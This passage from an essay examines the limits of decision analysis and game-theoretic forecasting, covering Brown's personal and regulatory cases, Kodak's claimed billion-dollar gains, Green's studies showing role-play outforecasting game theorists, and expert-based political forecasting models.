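| Doctor A | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Doctor B | 5 | 2 | 7 |

If the researcher reports that Doctor B decides better because she makes fewer errors, he assumes that missing a cancer is no worse than a false alarm. Doctor A missed 2 cancers and raised 10 false alarms, while Doctor B missed 5 and raised 2. If a missed cancer is as bad as n false alarms, Doctor A does better whenever 2n + 10 is less than 5n + 2, which means n is above about 2.7. Most patients would surely put n far higher. The researcher can see his mistake without knowing n exactly, but only if he asks how much worse a missed cancer is.

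Hullman's argument works well against people who rank decisions by their results while claiming to have no objective, but less well against other kinds of criticism. For example, we can condemn an official for taking a bribe without deciding how good the resulting contract was. A philosopher of science who read her post objected to her statement that every evaluation of decisions "in reality" assumes a decision problem. Hullman replied that the sentence showed how hard she finds it not to see everything as a decision problem.

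The reader who had modelled salmon fisheries gave her a practical example from his work helping Canada's fisheries department schedule when to open each location to commercial, sport and First Nations fishing. The department wanted a large catch and a healthy salmon population. His critic was right that the population estimates were very uncertain.

Suppose 300,000 fish have to survive to spawn, and opening one location would lead to a catch of 200,000. Opening it is safe only if at least 500,000 fish arrive. If the estimate ranges from 400,000 to 900,000, the model can't show whether opening it is safe. But someone who wants to open the location now has to argue either that at least 500,000 fish will come or that fewer than 300,000 need to spawn. Biologists can challenge the first claim, and people who depend on future catches can challenge the second. The disagreement is now more precise,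 even though the estimate of how many fish will come is no better. If the modeller instead reports only the midpoint of 650,000, people at the meeting may leave thinking that the fishery is safe, which is the overconfidence another reader warned about.

In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman distinguished two ways to use such a model. In forward analysis, people state their assumptions and accept the recommendation. In reverse analysis, they start from a recommendation they dislike and work back to find which assumption was wrong. He compared this with multiplication. Eight blocks that weigh 7 kilograms each should weigh 56 kilograms together, so if you can easily lift the pile, the number of blocks or their weight must be wrong.

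The comparison is helpful, but lifting the blocks checks the calculation independently, and a director's dislike of a model's advice may not. A director who dislikes the advice to close a factory may be responding to something the model left out, such as the effect on other suppliers, or he may just be fond of the factory. Reverse analysis helps him if he can name the missing consideration and show that it matters. It doesn't help if he simply changes the sales forecast until the factory stays open, because he had already made the decision.

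### Numbers that look better than they are

Rex Brown spent about 50 years applying decision analysis to problems from divorces to nuclear reactors. In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (Brown 2012), he recalls a statistician who dismissed the method as "sonking", from "the Scientification Of Non-Knowledge". Brown thinks the statistician had a point, because mathematics can make a subjective argument seem more authoritative than it is.

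His clearest examples come from safety regulation. American rules required an estimate of the probability that people would intrude on a nuclear waste site over 10,000 years. One analyst argued for one in a million, because that was the probability of mining there, and mining was the only kind of intrusion for which he had a validated figure. Brown and a colleague also reviewed an assessment of a reactor in which the analysts had treated more than half of the risk, including the risk from earthquakes, as zero because they did not have the data.

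In these cases the analysts produced a misleading number by trying to avoid subjective judgement. Leaving earthquakes out of the sum has the same effect as entering a probability of zero, which nobody believed. Brown recommends including an informed guess and labelling it as a guess. This seems right, but it depends on readers remembering the label. If an engineer guesses that the risk from earthquakes is 1 in 10,000 a year, a regulator may later quote the figure as if somebody had measured it.

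A second worry is that a model lets people avoid responsibility. One of Hullman's readers gave the example of a government using decision analysis to decide which families get health insurance subsidies. Some families will lose out under any policy. He did not object to officials using the analysis, but he did not want the decision automated, because he thought the people who made it should feel its consequences and answer for them. If the subsidy ends at twice the poverty level because of the analysis, a family just above that line may not know whom to blame. Another reader replied that large bureaucracies had already removed most of this responsibility without AI.

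Gelman thinks formal analysis can help people hold institutions to account. Businesses and governments often have to justify decisions as well as make them, and an explicit model lets outsiders see which assumptions led to a recommendation. He accepts that formal analysis is less useful to someone making a one-off personal decision.

Whether a model makes anyone more accountable depends on who can see the inputs. Brown once helped the Senate Judiciary Committee decide whether to support a bill on community crime prevention. A simple model, with weights for the effect on crime, the public cost and so on, clearly favoured the bill. But an influential association of police chiefs opposed it because it would have diverted money from the police, and the committee's chairman, Joe Biden, depended on the chiefs' political support. The analysts added a criterion called "electoral security" and let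 Biden fill in his numbers privately. The bill failed to pass. The model may have helped Biden see the trade-off he faced, but the public could not have learned from it how much weight he gave to his re-election.

### One person's decisions

Brown thinks that formal models seldom improve private choices such as medical or career decisions, although he had hoped for most of his career that they would. Most people who read about decision theory are more likely to face these choices than regulatory ones, such as how to regulate a reactor. Daniel Kahneman told Brown that around 1973 Kahneman and Amos Tversky expected decision analysis to "conquer the world". Kahneman then tried to introduce it at Israel's foreign ministry and called the result an "abject failure", but he still thought that many of its ideas had become part of good practice.

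Brown illustrates the difficulties with his own arthritic hip. At 55 he had to decide whether to have it replaced at once or wait ten years. He rated having the operation and never needing another at 90, having it and needing a second at 50, and waiting at 60. He put the chance of needing a second operation at 40 per cent.

- Operate now: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74
- Wait: 60

Brown's surgeon had advised him to wait. After seeing Brown's reasons, the surgeon admitted that he had given some of them too little weight and agreed to operate. Brown's exact estimate of the chance of a second operation hardly mattered, since operating was better as long as this chance was below 75 per cent. In another calculation, he assumed the chance was 10 per cent if he avoided jolting the hip and 50 per cent if he did not. He put the chance of jolting it at 20 per cent, which gives an overall chance of 0.8 ×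 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per cent.

Two months after the operation, he went to a high-impact aerobics class and dislodged the new hip. Twenty years later he was still limping. His decision to have the operation may still have been right, but he most needed a way to make himself follow the surgeon's instructions and an accurate idea of how likely he was to ignore them. The gambler who has to predict whether she will leave the casino needs the same two things.

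Building a model can also take up the time someone needs to notice what matters. Brown was driving to a class he was teaching and had about five minutes to decide whether to use a lane reserved for carpools. He calculated that avoiding a 50 per cent risk of being late was worth a 5 per cent risk of a $50 fine, and took the lane. He then realised that he would certainly be late if the police stopped him, and that he disliked breaking the law. He blames the calculation for distracting him from both points.

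Only his second point, that he disliked breaking the law, is a good reason to change the decision. If the fast lane would otherwise have got him there on time, a 5 per cent chance of being stopped means a 5 per cent chance of being late, which is still much better than 50 per cent. He could have worked this out with a few more seconds of the same arithmetic. He could not have worked out his dislike of breaking the law that way, and he says he would have thought of it if he had not been busy with the numbers.

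The cost of analysis also explains why companies may gain more than individuals. Brown cites a rule of thumb that improving a decision is worth about 1 per cent of what is at stake. By that rule, someone with $100,000 at stake should spend no more than $1,000, which would not buy much of an analyst's time. A company with $100 million at stake could spend $1 million.

There are exceptions, especially when a decision turns on a single quantity. Brown's daughter Karen was expecting twins and had to choose between a planned caesarean and trying to deliver both babies naturally. The worst outcome was to deliver one naturally and then need a caesarean for the other. She should try for natural births if the probability that both will succeed is above

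(planned caesarean − worst outcome) / (two natural births − worst outcome),

where each term is a utility. If she rates two natural births at 100, a planned caesarean at 70 and the worst outcome at 40, the threshold is 30/60, or 50 per cent. These ratings are only an illustration, but Karen was confident that her own probability was high enough, and that further research would not change her mind. She delivered both babies naturally.

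Brown thinks that people gain most from training in the theory, which they can then use informally. In 2011, when he was 77, he had lost ten pounds in a year, and his doctor recommended waiting. Brown reasoned that cancer is more common at his age, and that a steady loss of a pound a month would be very surprising unless he had cancer. Without putting numbers on these judgments, he asked for tests, which found an aggressive pancreatic cancer early enough for surgeons to remove it. The pioneers of decision analysis who went on to hold powerful positions told him that they never used the method explicitly but thought that learning it had helped them.

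This testimony comes from people who had spent years learning the method, and Brown does not compare them with equally able people who had not learned it. A patient who had only read that unexplained weight loss can be a sign of cancer might also have asked for tests. Brown's scepticism about formal models is easier to trust, because he had strong reasons to want them to work.

### A billion dollars at Kodak

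Clemen and Kwit (2001), in *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, used the company's records to estimate that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. They also credited it with more careful thinking about strategies and alternatives and a better understanding of risk. Clemen taught at a business school, but Kwit worked at Kodak, so this was partly the company's assessment of its own work.

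The harder problem is that nobody can observe what Kodak would have earned without the analysis. One can estimate the gain from such a project as the expected value of the option the company chose minus the expected value of the option it would otherwise have chosen. But if both values come from the analysts' model, errors in the model will tend to make the estimate too high.

Suppose a company plans to do A, and its analysts suggest B. Each is worth $10 million, but the analysts are equally likely to estimate it at $8 million or $12 million.

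| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Company chooses | Gain the analysts would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8 million | A | 0 |
| $8 million | $12 million | B | $4 million |
| $12 million | $8 million | A | 0 |
| $12 million | $12 million | A | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average reported gain is $1 million, although the company gains nothing by switching. After 100 such projects, the analysts would report a total gain of about $100 million. They would never report a loss, because the company switches only when the estimates favour B.

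Kodak's estimate could still be right. Many of its options must have differed greatly in value, and an analysis that stops a company from launching one hopeless product can easily pay for itself. But the estimate would be far more convincing if Kodak had compared the analysts' forecasts with later sales, or had analysed some decisions and let managers make similar ones in their usual way.

Even a proper experiment would be difficult for many choices. If 100 householders use decision theory to decide whether to buy hurricane insurance and another 100 do not, a year without hurricanes will make the uninsured in both groups look wise. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the payoffs and probabilities themselves. Hullman mentions a recent paper in which she and her colleagues used decision theory to help people choose, and the people's payoffs improved. Such results are good evidence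 that the theory can help when somebody supplies the objective, but they do not show whether an executive who is unsure of his goal will choose better after trying to define it.

### Game theorists and real conflicts

Forecasts are easier to check, because the forecaster does not have to say which outcome is best. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three competing companies. A private rival, Contact Energy, wanted to know how they would behave, so it had its executives role-play the companies' managers. The role-play correctly predicted what would happen, but the executives ignored it because it was so different from what they expected. Contact then tried game theory, which one of its managers later described as "no help at all".

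In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tells this story and then tests whether it is typical. He chose six real conflicts that few people would recognise, including a protest by artists over government support, a dispute between American football players and team owners, and a nurses' pay claim. Participants received a description of the conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions, one of which the parties had made.

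Some participants, mostly students, chose the decision they thought most likely. Others, also mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups, each playing one person in it, and the decision their group reached counted as its forecast. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 of them sent him a total of 99 usable forecasts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
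|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Deal between a manufacturer and its distributors | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists did somewhat better than unaided judgement on average, and Green found the difference statistically significant. But their lead came entirely from the drug company case. The forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong pointed out in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) that this case involved no interaction, because the company's board decided alone and the consumers it affected took no part. Without that case, the game theorists were right 28 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, while role-play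 was still right 61 per cent of the time.

Green's significance test also treats the 99 forecasts as independent evidence, although the same 21 people made them and they covered only six conflicts. If several theorists misread the artists' protest in the same way, their wrong forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

Some game theorists thought that Green had picked the wrong conflicts, so he added three of the types they preferred to five from the earlier research. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting* (Green 2004) covers all eight. The 23 game theorists were right in 31 per cent of 102 forecasts. Students who used only their judgement were right in 32 per cent of 357, so the small advantage that game theorists had in the first study had disappeared. Role-playing groups were right in 62 per cent of 105.

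### What the forecasts tested

Green's study can be criticised for testing game theorists rather than game theory, since nobody wrote down the nurses' payoffs, solved the game and compared the solution with what happened. Green accepted this from the start and defined game theory as what game theorists do when faced with practical forecasting problems. He also asked the theorists how they had reached their forecasts, and had five economics students rate the answers from 0 to 10 for signs that the writer had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts rated 3 or more were right 42 per cent of the time and the rest 37 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

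So most of the theorists seem to have used little formal theory. Four others declined to take part because they thought there was too little information, and six because they thought game theory was inappropriate for such problems. Their caution supports the objection that the inputs the theory needs are rarely available in practical problems. A theorist who cannot tell from two pages whether the nurses care more about money or about fair treatment cannot specify their payoffs. She has to guess like anyone else, and more training in solving games will not improve her guess. In Green's data, theorists with more than ten years' experience were right 33 per cent of the time, and those with less than five years' were right 39 per cent of the time.

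Green gave everyone the same information, which made the comparison fair but may have suited some methods better than others. Theorists who could choose what to find out might have asked about the nurses' savings or the hospital's budget. Most of the theorists spent less than 40 minutes on each conflict, although those who spent longer did no better. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". He expected models of self-interested choice to work best in anonymous markets, which would fit the drug company's result, but added that ordinary economic models do well there without game theory.

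Armstrong strongly defended the study, arguing that someone in a conflict wants to know whether consulting game theorists would help, and that the design favoured the game theorists because they had volunteered and had a reputation to protect. He is right that this is a practical question and that Green's experiments bear on it directly. But he was hardly neutral. He had long recommended role-playing, had supplied four of the six conflicts from his own earlier research, and had told Green in advance that the journal would publish the paper if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong acknowledged that it would be useful for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study.

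Role-playing has succeeded without anyone measuring the inputs that game theory requires. Someone playing an angry nurse hears an offer of a smaller rise than the doctors received, reacts to it and sees how the manager responds, without assigning a utility to accepting it. The group produces the preferences, beliefs and changes of mind that a game theorist would have to specify in advance. The players may get these wrong, as most of them did with the artists, but they also produce reactions that an analyst might never think of.

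A forecast can also be useful when it is wrong about the most likely outcome. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Unaided judges gave a 12 per cent chance that the contract would end, while 42 per cent of the role-plays ended that way. Both methods pointed to an agreement as the more likely outcome, but the parties cancelled the contract. Someone who had seen the role-play results would have had good reason to prepare for a cancellation.

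### A model fed by experts

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made much stronger claims for forecasts from game theory, saying that about 90 per cent of his are right. He asks specialists on a country or an issue to list everyone who will try to influence the decision, and to estimate three numbers for each: the outcome they favour on a scale, how much influence they have, and how much they care about this issue relative to others. A computer program then uses these estimates to predict how the players will put pressure on one another and what outcome they will settle on.

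A simpler calculation shows how useful the experts' numbers can be without game theory. Suppose a government is planning a pension reform, and positions on it range from 0 (no change) to 100 (the full plan). Each player's weight is its influence multiplied by how much it cares about the reform.

| Player | Position | Influence | How much it cares | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 80 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
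| Unions | 20 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Employers | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 16 |

The weighted average of the positions is (50 × 80 + 54 × 20 + 16 × 100)/120, or about 56, so the forecast is a reform a little over half as large as the plan. If the expert has badly underestimated the unions and their influence is really 100, the forecast falls to about 47, which is still a compromise near the middle. Rough inputs are therefore good enough for a rough forecast, but not for predicting whether the final figure will be above or below 50.

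Bueno de Mesquita's figure of 90 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well other methods did on the same questions. In 1995 Stanley Feder, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, published a comparison of an early version of the model with the agency's ordinary analysis. He reported that both were right about 90 per cent of the time, but that the model's forecasts were more specific and hit the exact outcome about twice as often. This suggests that many of the questions were not very hard for specialists, and that the model's advantage was that it made them commit to a definite answer. That advantage matters because a vague forecast is little use to someone who has to act on it. But Feder was reporting on a method that his own agency used, and outsiders could not check most of the cases.

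*The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson and colleagues, later made a more open comparison. It collected experts' estimates of what each EU government and institution wanted, and tested several models against the laws that resulted. Simple averages of the kind in the pension example did at least as well as most of the elaborate models, including one derived from Bueno de Mesquita's. The accuracy of the forecasts seems to have come mostly from the experts' knowledge of who wanted what, and how badly. That knowledge, which the game theorists who read Green's short descriptions lacked, let specialists forecast quite well with little more than a weighted average.
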